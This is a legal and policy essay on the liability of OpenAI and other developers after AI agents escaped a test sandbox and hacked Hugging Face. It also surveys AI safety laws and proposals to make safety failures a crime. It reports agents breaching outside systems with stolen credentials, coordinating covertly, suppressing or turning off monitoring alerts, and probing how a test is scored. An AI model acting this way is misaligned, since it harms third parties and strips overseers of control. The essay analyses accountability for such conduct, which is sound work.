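OpenAI published its account on 26 August. It attributed the attack to several models, mainly an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, and called the episode a "warning shot". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* the same day. It found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

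### What the logs can prove

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its records. These show what the agents did, such as which files they opened, but give less evidence of why. Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were looking for the solutions to the exercises. METR studied the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other, and concluded that the agents' main aim was to understand how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

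The difference hardly matters to Hugging Face, since the agents broke in either way, but it shows that a prosecutor with only the victim's logs could misread the purpose of an attack. OpenAI holds the records of the agents' reasoning. Federal law gives it no privilege to withhold them, and American investigators can demand them directly, unlike the Paris prosecutors seeking xAI's records.

Prosecutors could probably get such logs admitted as evidence without much difficulty. The hearsay rule, which excludes many second-hand statements, covers what people say. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that it did not apply to a location marker that Google Earth had generated automatically. Prosecutors would still have to show that the logs are genuine and complete. A model's written reasoning may also not match what produced its behaviour, so a jury should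 treat it with some caution.

Incomplete records could become a problem for the investigations. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In the Volkswagen case, employees deleted files, which led to an obstruction charge. If an agent deleted a log without anyone asking it to, the evidence would also be lost, but prosecutors would have no one to charge with obstruction.

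The most useful logs for determining guilt may be those that show when an employee first saw that agents had left the sandbox and what that employee did next.

### The official response

| Authority | Step in 2026 | Track |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama attorney general | Investigation and subpoena, August | Civil |
| Senator Josh Hawley | Senate inquiry, September | Neither |
| Federal Trade Commission | Inquiry into several AI companies, confirmed in September | Civil |
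| California attorney general | Subpoena on 1 October, lawsuit on 16 November | Civil |
| Delaware attorney general | Subpoena, reported on 2 November | Apparently civil |
| Arizona attorney general | Investigation of suspected intrusions into banks, announced on 18 November | Criminal |

Alabama acted first, issuing a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls broke state consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Consumer law is an odd fit for an attack on a company in another state, so the attorney general may have to rely on what OpenAI had promised the public about safety. Earlier in August, several states, including Alabama, had written to OpenAI demanding that it stop such cybersecurity tests until it could run them in a controlled way.

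Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". As a senator, he can demand answers but cannot prosecute anyone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer regulator, can impose orders, and an official confirmed to Reuters that it was looking at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The hack did not prompt that inquiry, which Axios reported had started before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion.

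Delaware may have more say over OpenAI than most states. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that the state's attorney general approved the company's conversion to a for-profit structure in 2025, on conditions that included safety oversight, and subpoenaed OpenAI a year later.

California's civil investigation has gone the furthest. In October the California Department of Justice said its subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. Apparently as a result of the subpoena or the talks around it, OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during tests, though not all of these were attacks on outsiders. By the time California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27.

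California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the suit also mentions other incidents, including one in which agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's spokesman responded that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that the suit appeared to single out one company. No court has ruled on the claims.

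California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, too little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count differently, for example by treating every misleading statement as a violation. The more serious threats are an order to change how OpenAI tests its models and the loss of any profits the court finds came from the misconduct.

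None of the civil authorities is known to have referred the Hugging Face intrusion to prosecutors, but agencies rarely announce referrals, so this is weak evidence that none has. The FBI has known about the attack since July, so federal prosecutors would not need a referral to open a case.

### Who committed the computer crime?

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A human employee of OpenAI who had done what the agents did would almost certainly be guilty.

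| What prosecutors must prove | Evidence at Hugging Face | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone got into a protected computer | The agents ran code on Hugging Face's machines | Easy to prove |
| They had no authorisation | Stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw | Easy to prove |
| They obtained information | Credentials and five datasets | Easy to prove |
| A person or company carried out the access | Employees started the test; agents left the sandbox | Disputed |
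| That person or company intended it | No known instruction or plan | Missing, on the public evidence |

The fourth item is a smaller obstacle than it appears, because federal law treats a person who wilfully causes someone or something else to commit a criminal act as if he had committed it himself. A hacker who sends an agent to rob a bank, for example, cannot avoid liability by blaming the agent. OpenAI's employees caused the agents to run, but this rule applies to them only if they wilfully caused the break-in, which is again a question of intent.

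OpenAI's employees did intend the agents to attack something. In criminal law, a man who shoots at one person and hits another is still guilty, because his intent transfers to the actual victim. But OpenAI had permission to attack its own exercises, so its employees had no criminal intent that could transfer to Hugging Face.

Another part of the Act punishes damage caused recklessly, but prosecutors must still prove that the offender accessed the computer on purpose. Victims who sue under the Act face a similar problem, because it excludes claims for the negligent design of software.

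OpenAI and California can both be right. OpenAI wrote in August that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", while California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The lack of human direction is a good answer to a charge of hacking but a poor one to a civil claim that the company should have built a better sandbox. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company cannot escape liability by saying its agents are unpredictable, because the legal test is whether it could foresee the kind of harm, and unpredictability is part of the risk it took. Blycha, Myint and colleagues are promoting their own system for registering agents, but their point about foreseeability rests on long-established civil cases.

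Earlier incidents could still matter to a prosecutor. Suppose a manager learned in June that agents had got into government websites, believed they would probably do it again, and avoided asking about the sandbox so that he would not have to stop the test. That would be close to wilful blindness, which courts treat as knowledge. If he merely thought the sandbox was good enough, that would be a mistake rather than wilful blindness. The public accounts do not date most of the 80 incidents, so it is hard to tell how much warning anyone had.

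Ignored warnings carry more legal weight when somebody dies. Just Security discusses Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents in which they had threatened people or other dogs. A jury convicted her of murder although she never wanted anyone to die, because under California law, knowing that one is endangering another person's life can be enough. If escaped agents shut down a hospital's systems and patients died, a record of ignored warnings might support a homicide charge against a manager, even though it would not prove hacking.

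In June 2026, a month before the intrusion, Executive Order 14409 directed the Attorney General to prioritise computer crimes committed with AI agents. A president can set prosecutors' priorities but cannot remove the requirement of intent from a statute, so the order makes most difference to people who send agents to break into networks on purpose. The 2025 order on overcriminalisation discourages regulatory charges against people who didn't know they were breaking the law, and neither order offers much support for prosecuting an accident.

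### Can an AI agent be an employee?

Companies don't have minds, so federal law attributes their employees' intent to them. A company is guilty if an employee or other representative commits a crime within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a case about illegal discounts that railway managers had given a sugar company.

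In the Hugging Face break-in, no one is known to meet every condition of the rule. The employees who ran the test were doing their job for OpenAI's benefit, but none of them is known to have committed a crime. The AI agents that broke in are not employees, and engineers calling them "agents" does not make them agents in law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that judges often follow, says that a computer program cannot be a legal agent and that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

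Prosecutors might try to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury combine the knowledge of several bank staff about cash withdrawals that the bank had to report. If one engineer knew that the agents tried to escape and another knew that the sandbox had a hole, prosecutors might argue that OpenAI knew both. That would show that the company knew of a risk, but not that it intended to break into Hugging Face, since no employee intended that.

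One argument for changing the rule is that companies could reduce their criminal risk by replacing people with software. If an employee steals a rival's passwords to win a contract, the company can be guilty. If an AI agent in the same job does this unprompted, the company probably isn't guilty, although it profits just as much.

Counting agents as employees would go too far the other way. A company can be guilty even when the employee disobeyed its instructions, as the court held in *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972). A developer running a million agents would therefore be guilty whenever one of them broke a law that the developer had told it to obey. It is also unclear what an agent's intent would be. The agents at Hugging Face were apparently trying to work out a scoring system, which made the test less useful to OpenAI, so a court might not find that they had acted for OpenAI's benefit.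 A failure-to-prevent offence would avoid these questions by punishing the company for its own poor precautions.

In the civil case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed, without having to decide what the chatbot intended. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

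### Arizona's criminal investigation

On 18 November Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. She didn't name the banks or the other companies. The investigation is separate from the Hugging Face matter but involves the same question about intent.

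Mayes has not said which law she has in mind. Arizona's computer tampering statute is broader than the federal Act in one respect, because it covers recklessly disrupting a computer network as well as deliberate intrusions. If an agent knocked a bank's services offline, prosecutors could argue that the developer had known of the danger and ignored it, without having to show that anyone intended the agent to enter the bank's systems. The statute would be less useful if the agent entered the systems but disrupted nothing, because prosecutors generally have to prove that unauthorised access alone was knowing.

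### The shooting and the intrusion compared

| | Florida State University | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the harm | A human, allegedly after advice from ChatGPT | OpenAI's agents |
| Who intended it | The gunman, if the charges are true | No known human |
| What prosecutors lack | Proof that OpenAI shared the gunman's intent | Proof that anyone at OpenAI had criminal intent |
| Useful records | Chat logs, account flags, policies on threats | Logs of both companies, staff messages during the test |
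| Position in early December 2026 | Criminal investigation and civil suit | Civil suit and inquiries; no known criminal investigation of OpenAI |

The Florida case is more attractive to a prosecutor because it has a crime, a dead victim's family and a suspect whose intent a jury can judge. But OpenAI is far removed from the suspect, Ikner, who was one of hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. OpenAI is much closer to the harm in the Hugging Face incident, because its own systems did the hacking during its own test, and there is no user to share the blame. Many people would hold OpenAI morally more responsible for that incident, but it is harder to prosecute because there may have been no guilty mind.

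Criminal liability would be more plausible in either case if an employee had seen the danger in time to stop it. OpenAI's employees do not always see a danger that early. On 20 September, according to California, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected it within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. Employees who have not read an alert do not have guilty knowledge, so here too the threat of prosecution could discourage a company from checking its alerts.

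## The AI safety laws in force and their civil penalties

The American cases against OpenAI rest mainly on general laws about consumer protection, public nuisance and crime. Newer laws impose safety duties specifically on AI developers. California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) on 2 August 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these five laws makes breaking its safety rules a crime for developers, though a manager can still commit a crime while breaking them, usually by lying to officials or destroying records.

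### What developers must do

The three American states' laws share much of their wording. They cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put most of the duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks and reduces them. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

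The developer writes its own framework, so it largely decides what the state can hold it to. A company breaks the law if it promises twelve named tests and runs eleven, but the attorney general would struggle to prove that it broke a promise of "appropriate testing". The developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The imagined developer's missing test concerned help with hacking, which these laws may not cover. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways. The list includes expert help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it includes cyberattacks only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. A model that coaches a human hacker may therefore fall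 outside the definition. The attorney general would have a better case if the developer had promised this test in its framework.

New York's law sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which gave the RAISE Act its current form, requires developers to report them within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts before they operate a frontier model in the state.

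Illinois adopted the same 72-hour deadline in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Starting in 2028, the act also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. METR, which compared these laws in July 2026, points out that the auditor checks whether the developer followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. The auditor might still catch the missing test by comparing the test plan with the report.

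The EU's threshold for the strictest duties is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, although the Commission's AI Office can exempt models above it or add models below it. Providers of those models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, whether or not a human directs them. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Under the Code, a developer sends the AI Office a safety report before putting a model on the market. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories. Meta has not signed, so it must show in some other way that it complies.

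South Korea requires developers of the largest models to manage risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Its law is broader than the American ones because it also covers matters such as labelling AI-generated content.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, general-purpose models | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety duties | Publish and follow a framework; publish test results; report incidents | As California, with a more detailed framework | As California, plus a yearly audit | Assess and reduce risks; keep documents; report incidents | Manage the risks of the largest models |
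| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Investigative powers in the law | None beyond the reports | Office can require further reports | Redacted audit report | Documents; access to the model | Documents; entry to offices |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | ₩30 million (about $20,000) |
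| False or misleading statements | Banned unless made in good faith and reasonable | As California | As California | Fines for misleading replies to the Commission | No specific fine |
| Is a breach of the safety duties a crime? | No | No | No | No | No |

The state laws do not authorize officials to enter a developer's offices or test its models. Attorneys general can use their general subpoena powers instead, as California did with OpenAI. Korean officials can enter offices, but the ministry can fine a developer for poor risk management only after the developer ignores an order to correct it. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the law's first year.

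The American penalties also have a gap for smaller developers. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clause in each state's law applies only to large developers. A start-up with a dangerous model could therefore break both rules without risking that penalty.

### Misleading statements

All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A developer has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company is therefore still liable for a misleading statement if its manager sincerely thought a failed test was meaningless but any competent engineer would have known better.

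California lawmakers added the good-faith defence before passing the bill. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York made a similar cut. Its superseded text, found in Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), capped penalties for breaches of the main safety duties at $10 million.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act sets the same maximum fine for misleading the Commission as for the breach itself, whereas EU competition law has a much lower maximum for obstruction than for cartels. A developer that lies to the Commission therefore risks a fine as large as the one it was trying to avoid, and possibly both fines if the lie fails to hide the breach.

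### The EU's powers, step by step

The Commission usually starts by asking for information. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand documents that show whether a developer has met its duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a misleading reply. The Commission could ask the imagined developer for the results of all twelve tests.

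If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can also do this to investigate a serious risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. The developer must give the evaluators access, which can extend to source code. The Commission could then run the twelfth test itself, as California did with Audi, although a model that recognises tests might behave well in the Commission's tests too.

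The Commission can then require changes under Article 93. It can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer its own commitments, which the Commission may make binding. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the end of the grace period in which developers had duties but the Commission could not enforce them.

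Finally, the Commission can fine a developer that broke the rules intentionally or negligently, refused access for an evaluation or ignored a required measure. It does not have to complete the earlier steps before doing so. For example, it can fine a developer for a misleading answer to its first request. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, as it can in competition cases.

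These powers come close to the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. They run from questions to a market ban, and leave out prosecution.

### Inspections of systems but not of models

The Commission cannot enter a developer's offices under the Act's provisions on models, although its competition officials can enter offices in cartel cases. National authorities can make unannounced inspections under a separate EU regulation on product safety, which the AI Act applies to AI systems (products built on a model). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and national authorities supervise most other AI within their borders.

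A national inspector could arrive without warning at a company that sells software for screening job applicants, but the Commission could not make an unannounced visit to the developer of the underlying model. The national power will have limited use until December 2027, because the EU has postponed most rules on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, until then.

The division is less clear for a developer that runs a chatbot on its own model. The AI Office supervises both, and the Act as first adopted gave it all of a national authority's powers over the chatbot. It might therefore be able to inspect the developer's offices to investigate the chatbot. If the courts applied the rule from the Deutsche Bahn case, officials could not use that visit to search for evidence about the model.

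The lack of inspections matters most when someone has hidden evidence. The Commission can run the missing test, but it cannot take the manager's laptop to find out why he deleted the result. If it asks for earlier drafts of the report, the company decides what to hand over, and employees have time to delete files, as some did at Volkswagen.

### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that was a Saturday.

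The office sent two sets of questions. The first covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission has not named its recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

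In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. According to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

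The European Commission does not appear to have ordered an evaluation, restricted a model or imposed a fine in the four months to early December. That is a short time by its standards, since it took 15 months to fine International Flavors & Fragrances over deleted WhatsApp messages. Several campaign groups and researchers think it has been too cautious. In an open letter, they urged EU leaders to use all their powers, including removing models from the market, and to build the capacity to check developers' claims about themselves. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that "the first three to six months" would probably set the tone for years.

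The Commission has reasons to be careful besides the risk of losing in court. In July President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law. The Commission also depends on developers for technical information, and a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue". Even so, a long dialogue would be a mistake if a developer gave inconsistent answers or an incident had shown that the developer's controls did not work.

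Enforcement of the state laws has been less visible. California seems to have brought no public case under SB 53 by early December. Its lawsuit against OpenAI seeks up to $2,500 per violation, which suggests that the suit relies on consumer law rather than SB 53, which carries a $1 million penalty.

### Are the fines large enough?

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual turnover and gains $100 million by skipping a test. The table applies the deterrence condition to the fines the developer could face.

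| Penalty | Amount | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, one maximum fine | About $20,000 | No chance is high enough |
| California, one violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| All three states, a first violation in each | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York, ten violations | $28 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU, a fine of 0.5% of turnover | $100 million | No chance is high enough |
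| EU, the maximum of 3% | $600 million | More than about 17% |

A developer that gained $100 million from a violation would face a maximum fine of $1 million in California, leaving it $99 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. The original $10 million cap would not have deterred it either. In New York, even if punishment were certain, the state would have to prove at least 35 violations before the penalties exceeded the developer's gain.

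The number of violations may therefore matter more than the cap. One missing test could lead to a false transparency report, a breach of the framework and a misleading statement on the company's website. A court might treat these as three violations or as one. The states could try to count each day or each reader as a separate violation, but SB 53 does not define a violation that way.

The EU's maximum fine is large enough to outweigh the gain if the Commission is willing to approach it. The fine on International Flavors & Fragrances was less than a sixth of the ceiling. The same fraction here would be about $90 million, which is less than the gain. For developers with a turnover below €500 million, the ceiling is €15 million. This could also be less than the gain, because a young company with little revenue could still attract $100 million in investment by releasing its model early.

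A market restriction could deter the larger developer better than a fine. If a fifth of its turnover came from the EU and depended on the model, withdrawing the model there would cost it about $11 million a day in sales. Ten days of lost sales would cancel the gain. The losses would start immediately, as with California's threat to withhold approval from Volkswagen, but innocent European customers would suffer too.

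A $1 million fine is not a credible threat to a company with $20 billion in turnover, but defenders of the state laws can give good reasons for passing a weak law instead of none. A developer that breaks its own framework may also lose customers, staff or insurance cover, and a published violation would help people suing over an injury. The laws may also be a first step. SB 53 was meant to establish what developers were doing before prescribing how they should do it, and a $10 million cap might have lost the bill votes.

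### The dispute over perjury in SB 1047

California came close to attaching a criminal penalty to false safety claims. In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. According to the official summary in a draft published by LegiPlex, the bill would have expanded "the scope of the crime of perjury".

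Start-up founders and investors objected strongly. Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, warned in a letter that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how others would misuse their software. Wiener answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so a developer who made an honest mistake would not be at risk.

Wiener was mostly right about the law. In California perjury carries up to four years in prison, but a person who honestly believed a false statement was true is not guilty. But his critics rarely made the narrower point that the state's penal code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. A manager who had to swear that a model posed no unreasonable risk might worry about that rule, because nobody can know how people will use a new model. The manager would have far less reason to worry about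 swearing that the company had run twelve tests and reported twelve results.

Wiener removed the perjury clause in August 2024, leaving only civil penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill the following month, mainly because it covered the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

The veto also kept the state from gaining a power to investigate. A later version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to give the attorney general access to their unredacted safety plans. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted information for five years but does not require them to show it to anyone.

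### Indirect routes to a criminal charge

Because the AI laws have no perjury clause, a prosecutor has to rely on other laws. The hypothetical manager could still face several kinds of charge, but each has a gap in what it covers.

Perjury requires an oath or a declaration under penalty of perjury. SB 53 requires neither for the reports it covers, so a false report is not perjury. If the attorney general sues the company and the manager lies in sworn testimony about why he deleted the line, that lie could be perjury.

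Federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to lie knowingly and wilfully to the federal government about something important. That law does not normally cover reports to a state office. But all three states let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state has approved one. A developer using this option would report to a federal agency, so a false statement in the report could be a federal crime, while the same statement to California would risk only a $1 million penalty. This option does not appear to be in use yet.

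States have false-filing offences of their own. In New York it is a misdemeanour to submit a document to a public office knowing that it contains a false statement, and a felony if the aim is to defraud the state. This could cover an incident report or the disclosure statement required by the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act itself provides only a civil penalty of $1,000 a day for false information in that statement (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The false-filing offence would probably not cover the framework or the transparency report, because developers publish those on their own websites. Prosecutors could instead charge fraud if the company used a false safety claim to get money from investors or customers.

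Obstruction charges depend on timing. Federal law punishes people who destroy records to impede a federal investigation, even one that has not begun, but it would not normally cover a purely state inquiry. In California, it is a misdemeanour to destroy evidence knowing that it is about to be produced in an investigation. The manager who removed a line months before anyone asked, and did not alter the test log, probably committed neither offence.

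In the EU, a fine is the only penalty the Commission can impose on a developer that lies to it. The European Public Prosecutor's Office handles crimes against the EU's budget, which don't include false answers about AI models. A national prosecutor might be able to use a domestic offence such as forgery, so the result could depend on where the company is based. In South Korea, a developer that misled the ministry could face a charge of obstructing officials by deception, which carries up to five years in prison, a far more serious penalty than the AI law's own fine.

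### Incidents that nobody has to report

Officials can discover most of these crimes only if they learn that something went wrong, and under the state laws they rely on developers to report it. OpenAI can argue that it had no duty to report the Hugging Face intrusion to California, although SB 53 had been in force for six months.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the intrusion qualify? |
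|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Apparently not; no known injuries or damage near $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputable |

The fourth category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit software weaknesses, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion might not apply. But the state would still have to show deception. The agents left their sandbox and exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, which evaded OpenAI's controls without necessarily deceiving anyone. The later episodes in which agents suppressed monitoring alerts fit the category better,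 but the state would also have to show that the behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

This gap was partly deliberate. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. They may have wanted to spare a small state office from thousands of trivial reports. As a result, a developer can lose control of its agents and have nothing to report if, by luck, no harm follows. The RAISE Act and SB 315 use the same four categories, so their shorter deadlines will not help with incidents outside them.

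The public learned of the Hugging Face attack anyway, because the victim disclosed it. But California apparently learned of most of OpenAI's other incidents only through a subpoena it issued after that attack became public.

Criminal referrals that started with incident reports would have the same gap. New York's office must consider passing the incident reports it receives to the attorney general. A separate state law lets the head of a department ask the attorney general to prosecute crimes connected with the department's work, so an incident report could lead to a criminal case. But if a developer correctly decides that an incident is not reportable, the office has no report to pass on. The developer also hasn't broken the reporting rule, so prosecutors cannot use a failure to report as evidence of a cover-up.

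The Commission could ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, including any that did not meet a legal definition, without waiting for a report. It could fine them for a misleading answer. American states could get some of the same information from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for the risk of such incidents if they reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can go to the attorney general before anyone has been hurt, and the attorney general can pass their report to the federal government.

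## Proposals to make AI safety failures a crime

A developer that breaks California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act risks a fine but not a conviction. Some American politicians and legal scholars want criminal penalties for AI safety failures. Some would imprison executives for building a forbidden system or releasing one against a regulator's orders. Others would convict the company itself when its AI does serious harm. Existing criminal law seldom allows this because no employee intended the harm.

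### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 two leading progressives, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced a bill that would permanently ban building or deploying "artificial superintelligence" in the United States. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the term covers systems that outperform human thinking in most domains or tasks, as well as systems that could destroy or disempower humanity. Companies would also have to stop work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of California's threshold. This pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear written rules.

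After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could inspect powerful models before release. It could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous model from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The power to approve products before release put the most pressure on Volkswagen. Officials could also revoke a charter, which would be the sanction at the top of the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite described.

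The penalties are far harsher than those in any AI law now in force. Tom's Guide reports that certain company decision-makers, and individuals unconnected to a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they broke the law recklessly. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, which is apparently what the sponsors mean by the "corporate death penalty". It could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation, which for an AI developer might include the model itself.

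Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious and unjustified risk and ignoring it. A director might be reckless if he saw test results suggesting that a model could modify its own functions and let training continue. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the director knew he was breaking the law, which is generally required in export cases. A director whose staff never ran the test would have a better defence, so the bill could discourage testing unless the department ran its own tests.

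Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compared the bill's 20-year maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is only partly right. Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme can bring up to 20 years, but the Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum of 25 years for developing an atomic weapon. Both offences require the person to act knowingly or wilfully. The AI bill's maximum sentence would be lower than the Atomic Energy Act's, but prosecutors would have to prove less about the defendant's state of mind.

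The sponsors do not explain in that summary how a case would move from the new department to prosecutors. The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes unless Congress provides otherwise, so the AI department would probably investigate cases and refer them to the Justice Department, as the IRS does. Congress could instead copy Japan and require a formal accusation from the AI department before anyone could bring charges. That would suit an offence that depends on a technical judgement about what a model can do, but it would also let a department under political pressure protect a company by doing nothing.

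A defence lawyer would probably attack the definition of superintelligence as too vague. A system might outperform most people but not the best experts, and there is no agreed list of domains from which to judge what counts as "most". Sanders and Casar originally included systems that could "match or exceed" human performance across a "broad range" of domains, but the bill they introduced three weeks later is narrower and requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains. But the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to deceive humans. Chatbots can already write convincing lies on request, so a literal reading might cover products on sale today.

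American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it prohibits. The sponsors could defend the bill by citing *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), in which the Supreme Court observed that a fault element can make a law less vague and that a business has less reason to complain of vagueness if it can ask the authorities what a rule means. The bill has a fault element, and the department could answer questions during the charter process. It would still be safer to make executives criminally liable only after the department had told them in writing that a particular system fell under the ban.

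Another objection is that the threat of prison would drive researchers abroad or out of the industry. However, the bill's prison terms seem to be aimed at people who make decisions, and an engineer who disagrees with his employer's plans may even welcome that. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Their views are poor evidence of what their colleagues would do, because they chose to support a ban.

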